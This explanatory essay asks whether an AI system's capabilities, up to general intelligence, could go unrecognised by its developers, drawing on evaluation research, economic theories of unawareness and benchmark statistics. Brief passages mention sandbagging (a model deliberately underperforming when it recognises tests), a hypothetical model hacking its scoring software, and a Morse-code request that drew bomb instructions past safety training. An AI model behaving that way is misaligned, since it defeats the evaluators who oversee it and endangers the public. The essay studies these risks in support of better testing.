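# Unknown unknowns in AI development: could a capable system be built without its capabilities being recognised?

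## What is an unknown unknown about an AI system?

An unknown unknown about an AI system is a fact about the system that nobody has thought to ask about. It may be a weakness, a habit of behaviour or an ability. The most far-reaching worry is that a developer could build a system with an important ability, test it for months and release it without ever discovering the ability, because none of the tests exercised it. In the extreme case, the developer would fail to notice that the system is general, meaning that it performs at or above human level across most kinds of intellectual work, though researchers disagree about how to define generality.

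The worry arises because developers don't write a modern AI system's abilities into it one by one. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, which is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Training begins with random parameters. An automatic procedure runs through an enormous quantity of text, measures how far off each prediction was, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A network that can translate French predicts the second half of a bilingual document better than one that can't, so the procedure shifts the parameters towards values that make translation possible, without an engineer building a part to do it. Later stages of training, which reward answers that people like or programs that run correctly, sharpen some abilities and add others in the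 same indirect way. The developer chooses the data, the objective and the amount of computing, but training doesn't produce a list of the resulting abilities.

Developers therefore learn what a system can do by testing it. An evaluation is one or more tests meant to find out what a system can do or tends to do; a benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks used to compare systems. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, break an evaluation into its parts: the capability in question, a task that stands in for it, a prompt (the text that gives the system the task), a metric for scoring the response, and an "operational context", which covers the settings, the auxiliary tools and the budget of text or queries. People choose each of these, beginning with which capability to test, and that first choice is where they miss an unknown unknown.

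Researchers take the possibility seriously. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, calls the science of evaluating frontier systems "nascent" and adds that people often discover unexpected capabilities, propensities or limitations after a system has been built and deployed. The agenda cites another report for the word "often" and gives no count of cases, so it is better evidence of what specialists believe than of how often such surprises occur.

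### Capability and performance

A capability is something a system can do under some realistic set of conditions, whether or not anyone has seen the system do it. A test score shows only what the system did on certain questions under one set of conditions. CeSIA's *Limitations*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation from a French AI safety centre, reports that relabelling multiple-choice options from letters to numbers, or adding a single space, can change accuracy by around five percentage points. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Those models could produce better answers, but whether a user saw them depended on an irrelevant remark.

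Elicitation means getting a system to show its best performance. Testers reword prompts, supply tools, allow more computing time, or train the model further on examples of the task (fine-tuning). Performance also depends heavily on the harness (or scaffold), the software that feeds the model inputs, stores its notes, gives it tools and carries out its actions. A language model alone only produces text, but in a good harness it can edit files, run a program, read the error message and try again.

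Greenblatt and colleagues give an informal answer to how much a tester can help a system before the help itself does the task, since they knew of no rigorous one. A system *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it for some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. In their example of translating single words from French, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not.

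The line is harder to draw than that example suggests. CeSIA recounts that researchers at Google DeepMind put a grammar book and a dictionary of Kalamang, a language with about a hundred speakers, into the prompt of a Gemini model, which then translated from Kalamang into English. By the dictionary rule, the model lacked the ability to translate Kalamang. But it could learn a language from reference books, which is arguably the more important ability, and a tester working down a list of languages might never have thought to include it.

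The definition also leaves out capabilities that fine-tuning could easily bring out, as Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge. The wider definition, which covers any realistic conditions, is better for the question of unrecognised systems. Anyone with a copy of a model's parameters can fine-tune it and put it in a new harness, and what the model does then matters as much as what it did in the developer's tests.

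*Position* (2025) argues that AI evaluations need an explicit theory of capability. It traces many failures of current practice to evaluators treating scores as measurements of capability without stating what "capability" means in the context of the benchmark. This matters for unrecognised abilities because evaluators cannot tell how far a score might understate a capability if they have not said which capability it is supposed to measure.

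### Known to whom?

Donald Rumsfeld, then the United States Secretary of Defense, made the vocabulary of knowns and unknowns famous at a press briefing on 12 February 2002. Asked about the lack of evidence that Iraq's government had supplied terrorist groups with weapons of mass destruction, he distinguished between known knowns, things we know we know; known unknowns, things we know we do not know; and unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know". American defence contractors were already using the terms by the late 1960s, and they called unknown unknowns, the worst sort, "unk-unks".

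A known known might be an AI model's score on a standard mathematics test that its developer has run many times. How well the same model finds flaws in unfamiliar software is a known unknown if someone has asked but nobody has found out. An unknown unknown would be a kind of ability that is not on anyone's list of things to test.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) sorts 210 safety benchmarks by a version of this scheme, with a fourth category for "unknown knowns", which are theoretical risks or documented phenomena that nobody currently identifies in practice. Most of the benchmarks cover risk types that their makers defined in advance. The paper places 33 under known unknowns, five under unknown knowns and two under unknown unknowns. This imbalance arises partly because a benchmark is a fixed set of questions that somebody had to think of.

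Rumsfeld's "we" hides a difficulty, because people do not all know the same things. An older scheme makes this explicit. In 1955 the psychologists Joseph Luft and Harrington Ingham drew up the Johari window, a two-by-two grid that sorts facts about a person by whether the person knows them and whether others do. With an AI developer in the place of the person, the grid looks like this:

| | Outsiders know of the capability | Outsiders do not know of it |
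|---|---|---|
| **The developer knows of it** | A published capability | A trade secret |
| **The developer does not know of it** | Users found it first | Nobody has recognised it |

Greenblatt and colleagues build the same relativity into their definition of a hidden capability. Suppose that the right prompt would bring out a capability, and that an auditor has no idea what that prompt is. The capability is then hidden *from the auditor*, and it can be hidden from the developer in the same way. Their experiments used models that performed well only when the prompt contained a password, so one and the same capability was plain to anyone with the password and hidden from everyone else. (Luft and Ingham used "hidden" for something else, the things a person knows and conceals, which correspond to the trade secret in the table.)

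*Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014), a survey of the economic literature, describes the owner of a firm and a possible buyer discussing a sale at $100 a share. The owner has in mind a possible lawsuit that would take $20 off each share, but the buyer has never thought of a lawsuit. The buyer has in mind a possible innovation that would add $20, but the owner has never thought of that. Each knows that the other is missing something. What is "unknown" about the firm is therefore different for the owner and the buyer. The same can be true of an AI developer and an outside tester. The developer may have seen behaviour in training that the tester would never think to look for, while a tester who has spent years breaking into computer networks may think of uses for a model that its makers have not.

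A capability that a developer knows about and keeps secret is therefore a different problem. Disclosure laws, outside audits and whistleblower protections all address it, because someone knows and could tell. None of these measures would reveal a fact that nobody knows. The distinction can be less clear in a large company, where one engineer may have noticed an odd result that was never reported to the people who decide on release. The capability is then an unknown unknown to those people, although the company could loosely be said to have known about it.

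### Untested, under-measured, misread

An ability can go unrecognised because no one tested for it. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compares the questions in six widely used benchmarks with a list of capabilities and propensities that concern regulators under the European Union's AI Act. It found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication, self-improvement, or AI research and development. Five questions concerned autonomy. Seventeen concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons capabilities, and 16 of those came from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Even high scores on all six benchmarks could therefore give no information about several of the abilities that regulators care about most.

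A zero in this count does not mean that nobody has tested for the capability, because developers and institutes run separate evaluations for dangerous capabilities. Every capability on the list also already has a name, so in Rumsfeld's scheme these are known unknowns that the benchmarks don't adequately cover. Only past cases can serve as evidence of unknown unknowns, because identifying a current one would make it a known unknown.

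A capability is under-measured when people test for it and get a result well below what the system can do. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at first appeared unable to play the computer game Minecraft. Researchers on a project called Voyager then built a harness that let GPT-4 control the game through ordinary queries, with no access to the model's parameters. CeSIA uses the episode to illustrate how hard it is to interpret a failed test. The earlier testers were looking for the right ability, but their setup failed to reveal it. The ability arguably belongs to the harness as much as to GPT-4, but this makes little difference to someone deciding whether to release the model, because anyone who can send it queries can write a harness.

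People can also have all the evidence in front of them and miss what it means. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives an example in which Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson are in a house with a dog and a cat. The dog would have barked at a human intruder, and the cat would have howled at an intruding dog. The night is silent, so Holmes concludes that nobody came. Watson hears the same silence but concludes nothing, because it does not occur to him that silence is evidence. Similarly, AI testers might have a complete log of a model abandoning the set method and reaching the correct result by a route nobody anticipated, but file the run under "did not follow instructions" because it does not occur to them that the run could be evidence of a capability.

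Machine-learning papers also use "unknown unknown" in a narrower sense. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, and later Lakkaraju and colleagues, apply the phrase to inputs on which a predictive model is confident and wrong. If every dog in a classifier's training pictures is black and every cat is white or brown, the classifier may label a white dog a cat with great confidence, and the user can't tell from its output that it is wrong. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses the phrase for a type of failure that has not yet appeared in testing. It helps to check which meaning a paper uses, because a method for finding confident errors may do nothing to find an unsuspected ability.

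### Why an unlisted possibility has no probability

A tester can assign a probability to a known unknown. For example, a tester may judge it 30 per cent likely that a model can find a certain class of software flaw. The estimate may be badly wrong, but it refers to a defined event. In probability theory, an event is a subset of all the states the world might be in. If nobody has conceived of an ability, the tester cannot write down the subset of states in which the model has it, and so cannot assign it a probability.

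An unknown unknown is a deeper kind of ignorance than what economists usually mean by uncertainty. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. If an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are yellow or black in unknown proportion, a bet on red is a risk, while a bet on yellow involves Knight's kind of uncertainty, which later writers call ambiguity. In both bets the gambler knows the possible colours. If the urn also contains a green ball and nobody has thought of green, the gambler is in a third condition, which Schipper calls unawareness and describes as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information.

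Economists have found it surprisingly hard to define unawareness precisely. In 1994, Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini proposed that a person is unaware of an event if she does not know it and does not know that she does not know it. With *K* for "knows", *U* for "is unaware of", *E* for an event and ¬ for "not", their definition is *U(E)* = ¬*K(E)* ∩ ¬*K*¬*K(E)*. Rumsfeld used almost the same words eight years later.

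Dekel and colleagues found the definition too loose because it allows a person to be "unaware" of something and still have knowledge about it at a higher level. Watson, on the silent night, does not know that there was an intruder of either kind, and does not know that he does not know. Oddly, the same model implies that he does know that he does not know that he does not know. They concluded that genuine unawareness must mean having no positive knowledge at any level. Their example is a man who is having a house built and never considers that city regulations might forbid his driveway. It would be absurd to say that he knows he does not know about the regulations.

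They then showed that the ordinary model of knowledge has no room for such a man. In Schipper's short version the proof needs four conditions:

1. If a person is unaware of an event, she does not know it and does not know that she does not know it.
2. She never knows that she is unaware of that particular event.
3. If she is unaware of an event, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.
4. She knows whatever is true in every state, for instance that one of the states in the full set *S* must occur.

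Each condition sounds harmless. Suppose she is unaware of *E*. By condition 3, she is also unaware of her unawareness, so *U(E)* lies inside *U(U(E))*. By condition 1, applied to *U(E)* instead of *E*, *U(U(E))* lies inside *¬K(¬K(U(E)))*, which means she does not know that she does not know of her unawareness. But by condition 2 she does not know of it in any state, so *¬K(U(E))* is the full set *S*. She therefore does not know *S*, which contradicts condition 4, that she always knows *S*. So there is no state in which she is unaware of *E*, and since *E* could be any event, she is never unaware of anything.

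The intuition, according to Dekel and colleagues, is that a person who is unaware of some possibility cannot fully understand the state space, while the usual models require her to. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) argues that the theorem does not show what people have taken it to show, and that standard models may be inadequate for only one of three notions of awareness. Other economists kept the result and changed the model. One revised model, which Schipper attributes to Jing Li, describes the world by a set of yes-or-no questions and a person's awareness by the questions she has in mind. This fits AI testing closely, since a suite of evaluations is a list of questions.

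Whichever side is right about the formalism, a team that lists a new model's possible capabilities and spreads 100 per cent of its belief over combinations of them has assumed that the list is complete.

In ordinary Bayesian updating, evidence can only rule out possibilities, and the probabilities of the rest rise to compensate. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, study how probabilities should change when a discovery adds possibilities. Their rule reduces the probabilities of the old possibilities by the same proportion to make room for the new ones, so the odds between the old ones stay the same. Suppose a tester thinks that a model will fail a task with probability 0.6 and complete it with probability 0.4, and then learns of an outcome that had not occurred to her: the model breaks into the scoring software. If she gives that outcome a probability of 0.2, failure drops to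 0.48 and honest completion to 0.32, so the odds between them are still three to two. The rule does not determine whether 0.2 was the right probability for the new outcome, and it gives her no help before the discovery.

Karni and Vierø also distinguish discovering a new consequence from discovering a new link between things already known. Columbus, sailing for India, presumably weighed drowning, turning back and losing ships, but nobody had considered finding a new continent. In Panama, French doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever but not the link between them. Many surprises about AI systems are of this second kind. For example, people knew about both GPT-4 and Minecraft before they learned that GPT-4 could play the game. In the theory, a link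 that people have dismissed as impossible has probability zero, and ordinary updating can't raise it. A tester who has ruled out a capability may therefore be as badly placed to discover it as one who never considered it.

### Does naming the risk turn it into a known unknown?

An obvious objection to the whole subject is that anyone who writes "this system may have capabilities that nobody has thought of" has now thought of them. On this view, the unknown unknown has become a known unknown.

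The objection is half right. A person can reason about her own incomplete list, and economists now model how she does it. Karni and Vierø's earlier work described decision-makers who extended their list after every surprise and then believed it complete again, however often this had gone wrong. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) drops that assumption and adds an item to the list of consequences, labelled *x*, which stands for "none of the above".

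Their example is a choice between two drugs for the same condition. Each drug may succeed, fail, or have some long-term effect, *x*, that nobody can yet describe, which makes nine combinations of outcomes. A doctor can fully describe the four that contain only success and failure, but the other five include *x*. She can still hold a belief about how likely those five are and act on it, perhaps by preferring the drug with the longer record. But she cannot know whether *x* stands for one side effect, twenty, or none, and she cannot order a blood test for it.

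So people can know about the category without knowing what is in it. Schipper likewise says that a person may know that in principle there are events she is unaware of, but she cannot know that she is unaware of a specific event. An AI developer can add a row marked "other" to its list of capabilities and assign it a probability of 10 per cent. But nobody at the company can write an evaluation for that row, choose a score at which to stop, or plan a safeguard that fits it. They could do all of these for a known unknown, so labelling the category does not turn its contents into known unknowns.

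The catch-all is still useful because it can make people more careful in general, even if they don't know what to be careful about. Walker and Dietz (2011), in *A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness*, describe decision-makers who know they are missing something, and define "ignorance aversion" as a dislike of uncertainty that comes from factors one is unaware of. A developer with that attitude might release a model in stages even after it passed every test.

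The record of past surprises can also help estimate the size of the catch-all. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) considers a person who samples objects one after another and sometimes meets a kind she has never seen. Each time a familiar object turns up, she can revise her estimate of further novelty. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* addresses a similar problem in AI, aiming to control the probability of meeting a kind of failure not seen before. A developer runs the system on independent inputs from a fixed distribution, which is meant to match the system's eventual use. The procedure requires a function that determines whether an output contains a failure, and another that determines whether that kind of failure is new.

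Those requirements limit what such a number covers. It holds for the inputs that the developer sampled, and people may use a released system in ways that resemble none of them. It also counts only what the failure detector flags, and an unsuspected ability may not look like a failure. The ability may appear as a correct answer that is slightly too good, or not appear at all because no input required it.

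A discovery can shrink the catch-all or enlarge it. Karni and Vierø point out that each new region explorers found left less of the Earth to discover, whereas discovering the structure of DNA answered some old questions but raised so many others that biologists had reason to think they were more ignorant than before. Their theory allows for both outcomes and does not predict which will occur. When a user happens to find something that a model's developer never tested for, the developer has one fewer thing to discover but may also have good reason to raise its estimate of how many remain.

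## What is the argument that a general system could exist unrecognised?

The argument that a developer could have a general system without knowing it starts from how training works and ends with what tests can show. It has five premises:

1. Training produces capabilities that nobody specified.
2. Evaluators see a system's behaviour only on the tasks, and in the setups, that they choose.
3. They choose from the capabilities they anticipate.
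4. A failed test does not establish that the system lacks the capability.
5. Capabilities can grow faster than people build good tests for them.

If all five are true, a system may be more capable, and more general, than its test record shows.

The premises show only that a general system may exist unrecognised. Testers check for the abilities they think of, and a failed test does little to show that an ability is absent, so a test record gives only a lower bound on what a system can do. The system might be able to do nothing more. But there is reason to expect more, because training produces abilities nobody asked for, which leaves the developer without a specification to compare the record against. And if abilities grow faster than tests, testers who catch up with one system will fall behind again with the next. A reader could accept all of this and still think, based on past surprises,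 that the abilities testers miss are usually minor.

### Where the argument comes from

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on catastrophic risks from AI, give the fullest statement of the argument in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They accept that a system that completes a task has shown that it can do so, but they deny that tests can establish an upper limit on its abilities, since nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out its best performance. In their main example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of the buffer overflow flaws (a kind of memory error) in one benchmark. In a better harness, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

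Barnett and Thiergart's section on "unknown unknown risks" is about how evaluators choose what to test. Evaluators begin with threat modelling, which means listing the ways a person or a system could cause harm, and they can only list the ones they think of. Barnett and Thiergart expect important omissions because AI systems learn from different material than people do, and in a different way. They suggest that a language model also trained on genomic data might spot biological threats that human experts miss. If a future system could pick up new abilities by itself, it would have no fixed set of capabilities to list. The reasoning is plausible, but the genomic model is hypothetical, and the section cites no actual case of an ability that evaluators missed for this reason.

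The companion paper turns the worry into a checklist. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that a developer can infer safety from tests of an existing model only on three assumptions:

- The evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm.
- The test tasks are good stand-ins, so that a system that fails the stand-in could not do the dangerous thing itself.
- The evaluators have drawn out the system's full capabilities.

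The stand-in assumption fails if the system can reach the dangerous result by a route nobody expected, because it may not need the skill the stand-in measures. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers state and defend these assumptions, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate.

Barnett and Thiergart are less pessimistic about misuse than about systems that act on their own. To rule out misuse, evaluators only have to be better than attackers at finding capabilities, and a developer can give evaluators advantages that attackers lack, such as permission to fine-tune the model. But an autonomous system might use abilities that no human knows how to bring out, so evaluators would have to get close to the "true limit" of what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to show that evaluators have done this.

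On the premise about training, *Declare and Justify* adds that developers sometimes do not know what a system can do even after testing it. It also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who called predicting a model's abilities before training "a fun guessing game". Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is a more recent example. According to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the model can control robots even on tasks it never explicitly trained for. It scored 64.9 per cent on a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, against 27.6 per cent for Fable 5.1. This supports the premise about training but does not show that such abilities go unnoticed, because somebody tested for this one.

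*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that people did miss. A system consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, and people discovered this only after its release. The developer presumably knew that the model had read about explosives and could decode Morse; the surprise was that the combination got past its safety training. Song and colleagues conclude that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. More than 100 specialists from 11 countries took part in the conference behind the document, so the view is not limited to one institute.

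Barnett and Thiergart worry that AI systems will take over AI research. Capabilities might then improve faster than human evaluators could follow, and people who no longer understood the research would not know what to test for. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, calls the shortfall in testing the "evals gap".

All of these writers are concerned with particular dangerous capabilities. It takes a further step to get from there to an unrecognised *general* system.

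### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The argument has a weak and a strong conclusion, which are easy to confuse. The weak one is that an important capability of some system goes unrecognised for some months. The strong one is that a fully general system exists and nobody, including the company that built it, recognises it as general.

The weak conclusion requires only that training produces one important ability nobody specified, and that testers either don't test for it or test for it with a poor setup. This could happen even if tests were keeping pace with capabilities overall. Rapid growth in capabilities makes it likely to happen repeatedly.

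A badly chosen list of tasks can easily miss one ability, but a general system would go unrecognised only if testers missed almost all of its abilities at once. That is implausible because a general system, by definition, has a wide range of abilities. Suppose a system performs at human level in 80 per cent of the kinds of intellectual work, and testers try ten kinds, chosen without regard to what the system is good at. The chance that all ten fall in the remaining 20 per cent is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. The figures are invented, but similar ones lead to the same conclusion.

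Something would have to spoil the results on nearly all the tasks at once. Every tester's harness might lack the same crucial part, such as a way to keep notes over weeks of work. The system might sandbag, meaning it recognises tests and deliberately underperforms on them. Or people might see good results on all the tasks and not accept that they amount to generality. The strong conclusion therefore depends on an extreme version of the premise about failed tests. It also requires a sixth assumption, that the developer, outside testers and users all miss the shared obstacle.

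### Would a general system stand out on ordinary tests?

The objection with the most data behind it is that AI systems' scores on different tasks rise together. If a model that is unusually good at mathematics also tends to be good at programming and science questions, testers don't need to think of every ability, because a general system would do so well on existing tests that testers would know to look further.

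The Epoch Capabilities Index shows the pattern. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single scale of "general capability". Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which rests on one equation:

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α<sub>b</sub>(*C*<sub>m</sub> − *D*<sub>b</sub>))

Here *C*<sub>m</sub> is the capability of model *m*, *D*<sub>b</sub> is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α<sub>b</sub> sets how sharply scores on it rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. In the paper's units, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, in its high setting, has a capability of 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark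 with a difficulty of 1.60 and a slope of 2, GPT-4 would score 50 per cent and GPT-5 about 89 per cent.

Ho and colleagues estimated the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties by fitting them to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They acknowledge that a single number cannot really capture what a model can do, and say they chose one for simplicity. The fit is still fairly good, accounting for about 81 per cent of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The published index uses the same method on a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

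Epoch AI's other analyses support this. When Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, the median correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the combination of benchmarks that best separates the models accounts for about half the variance in the data. Every listed benchmark counts positively towards that combination.

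Part of this agreement comes from the choice of models. A model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test, so benchmarks agree more when they cover many years of models than when they cover only recent ones, as Epoch cautions. Most of the remaining half of the variance looks like noise, which weakens it as evidence for hidden talents. Epoch found only one further pattern, of borderline significance. It separates models that are good at operating computers but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile, and the five models at its high end were all versions of Claude.

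A more serious gap in the objection is that the equation can't estimate a benchmark's difficulty without scores from it, so it can't predict how a model will do at something for which no test exists. The correlations are between tests that people thought of, many of which are similar. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the index as capturing a propensity to score highly across benchmarks, which may be a distorted reflection of capability. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index score despite being very capable in its domain.

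The cause of the correlations determines how far they extend to untested abilities. Epoch describes two possibilities, which would produce roughly the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all the abilities and developers work on each one.

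Neither world supports the strong conclusion. In a deep world, a model would have many untested abilities, but its high general score would give people good reason to suspect them. In a contingent world, the general score would be a poor guide to untested abilities, but there would be few of them, because nobody had done the work to create them. A single unrecognised ability requires only a world between these two, where enough skill carries over between tasks to produce an ability nobody trained for, but not so much that the ability always tracks the index. The Claude pattern fits this, though Epoch calls it weak evidence. A better test would check whether scores on an unusual task follow the index, but Epoch points out that it is hard to know what is unusual for a model without knowing what was in its training data.

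### Smooth trends and sudden abilities

A second reason for doubt is that progress on the index has been regular. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which write out long working before they answer) appeared. A developer can use this trend to estimate roughly what its next model will score, so a general system would probably not surprise it.

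The trend has changed before, though. Epoch AI dates a 90 per cent acceleration to April 2024, so forecasts based on the earlier trend would have been too low. Progress may have accelerated again since. Globaïa, which charts Epoch's figures, puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026, whereas a rise of 14 points a year from the 162.5 that Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 in June would lead to only about 168. One score a few points above the trend is weak evidence, particularly as Epoch re-estimates the whole index whenever it adds results.

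Even a trend that held perfectly would forecast a score, not the tasks a system could do. Ho and colleagues raise this problem when they ask which tasks to expect from a future system that is better than today's best by twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Their partial answer is to convert the capability score into a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. The two measures correspond closely, but a time horizon does not specify what kinds of task the system could do.

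Individual abilities can also improve suddenly while average performance rises steadily. *AI governance challenges part 1*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, notes that larger models mostly improve gradually but have sometimes gained abilities sharply, such as answering questions in Farsi or doing complex arithmetic. Developers try to get advance notice by testing for precursors, easier abilities that should appear before a dangerous one. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart identify seven assumptions behind such forecasts, including that the dangerous ability really requires the precursor and that enough time passes between the two for developers to run a test. They accept that a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write code with a hidden back door. But if one underlying improvement produces both the precursor and the dangerous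 ability, they appear together and the test warns developers too late.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises a similar doubt about Anthropic's biological tests, on which each model does modestly better than the last. He expects that some model will eventually bring a step change, and he is not convinced that the method would detect it in advance. This is an informed opinion about one company's tests rather than a measurement.

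### Sellers and users

AI companies also have strong reasons to find out what their products can do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists accomplishments from testing before release, including three working electronic devices designed from scratch, solutions to two open problems in black-hole physics, and a machine-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, finished in 30 hours. A company that publishes such a list would also want to announce a general system.

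After release, users try a model on a far wider range of tasks than any test team does. A million people signed up for ChatGPT within five days of its release by OpenAI. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick describes asking the same model to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a games console, devise a business, rebuild a literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and write an original research paper, a mixture that no standard benchmark contains.

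User discovery supports the weak conclusion more than it counts against it. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a company has to deploy a model to a million people before it discovers some of the things the model can do. If so, companies release models with abilities they have not recognised. The think tank compares evaluators to people on an Easter egg hunt who don't know how many eggs there are, which leaves users to find the rest. Users find some abilities more readily than others. They look for what is useful or amusing to them, while companies look for what will sell, and an ability that is none of these could go unnoticed for a long time.

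The objection is much more powerful against the strong conclusion. It is hard to imagine millions of people using a fully general system for their own work every day without many of them realising that it could do that work. The reply can therefore only apply to systems that the public can't use. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic already had a newer internal model when it released Fable and Mythos 5.2. The company also limits Mythos, the version with looser safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, to approved organisations. Nobody outside the company can explore an internal model, and few can explore Mythos's abilities in those two fields. But the developer's own staff can explore both, so a general system would stay unrecognised only if the people with the best access and the strongest commercial reason to find it missed it.

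### Are the missing pieces really there?

A sceptic can also point to what the best systems still do badly. AI researchers call such systems "jagged" because they are excellent at some tasks and surprisingly poor at others that seem no harder. The systems may lack something that general intelligence requires, in which case no amount of testing will reveal general intelligence in them. This is a simpler explanation than the one a believer in the strong conclusion might give, which is that the weak spots are failures of testing and a better harness would reveal a general system underneath.

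Recent results support the sceptical view. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports trying six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) in July announced a benchmark that uses a complex board game to test learning from experience, and suggested that AI systems struggle with it. Mollick, who calls Fable 5.2 "almost" a general intelligence, found that its research paper had grown to 182 pages because it added an analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. When he pointed out problems of taste in the Auden course, the model fixed them in minutes, but it had not identified them itself.

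Hong's result is also relevant to the argument from correlated scores, because the models with the highest general scores still fell short at ordinary office work. A high index score is therefore not a reliable sign of a general system. But people relying on the index would have overestimated these models, whereas the argument requires them to underestimate a system.

A defender of the argument can reply that the setup may have caused these failures, as it did when GPT-4 first failed at Minecraft. Barnett and Thiergart add that a system with only partial skill at the components of a task might learn the rest from its prompt. Both points are sound, but they show only that a hidden general system is possible. They give no reason to think that a different setup or prompt would remove today's weaknesses, and people who use the models with many different tools keep reporting similar ones.

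The sceptic's explanation still allows a general system to surprise people in one way. If a single weakness, such as poor learning from experience, holds a system back on many kinds of work, one improvement in training or in the harness could remove that weakness from all of them at once. The system would then be general, and its earlier test results would be out of date until someone repeated the tests.

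## Why does a failed test not show that a capability is absent?

A pass shows that a system can do a task, if the testers have ruled out cheating and leaked answers. A failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have used a poor setup, stopped too soon, or tested a system that was holding back. The strength of this evidence depends on the test's sensitivity, which is how often the test detects the capability in systems that have it.

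Suppose that testers give 100 models the same test, and that 20 of the models have the capability. With a sensitivity of 90 per cent, 18 of those 20 pass and two fail. The 80 models without the capability all fail too, so two of the 82 failures, or 2.4 per cent, come from capable models. With a sensitivity of 50 per cent the share is 10 in 90, or 11 per cent, and with a sensitivity of 20 per cent it is 16 in 96, or 17 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the same figures for a single model that testers consider 20 per cent likely to have the capability:

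P(capable | failed) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the probability before the test and *s* is the sensitivity. If the test never exercises the capability, *s* is zero and the probability stays at 20 per cent, however badly the model does.

Testers rarely know *s*, the sensitivity of their test. Medical researchers can measure the sensitivity of a blood test by trying it on patients whose illness they have confirmed in some other way. AI testers seldom have a model that they know has the capability, and they have none if no model has ever shown it, so they have to guess *s*. A tester who thinks sensitivities of 90 per cent and 20 per cent are equally likely should use the average, 55 per cent. A failed test then leaves a 10 per cent probability that the model has the capability, four times what she would have concluded by assuming a sensitivity of 90 per cent.

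More tests help only if they would miss the capability for different reasons. If a model fails two tests that each have a sensitivity of 50 per cent and err independently, the probability that it has the capability falls from 11 per cent after the first failure to 6 per cent after the second. It stays at 11 per cent if the same faulty harness would have spoiled both tests. Better prompts and harnesses raise the sensitivity, sometimes greatly.

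### When success is rare

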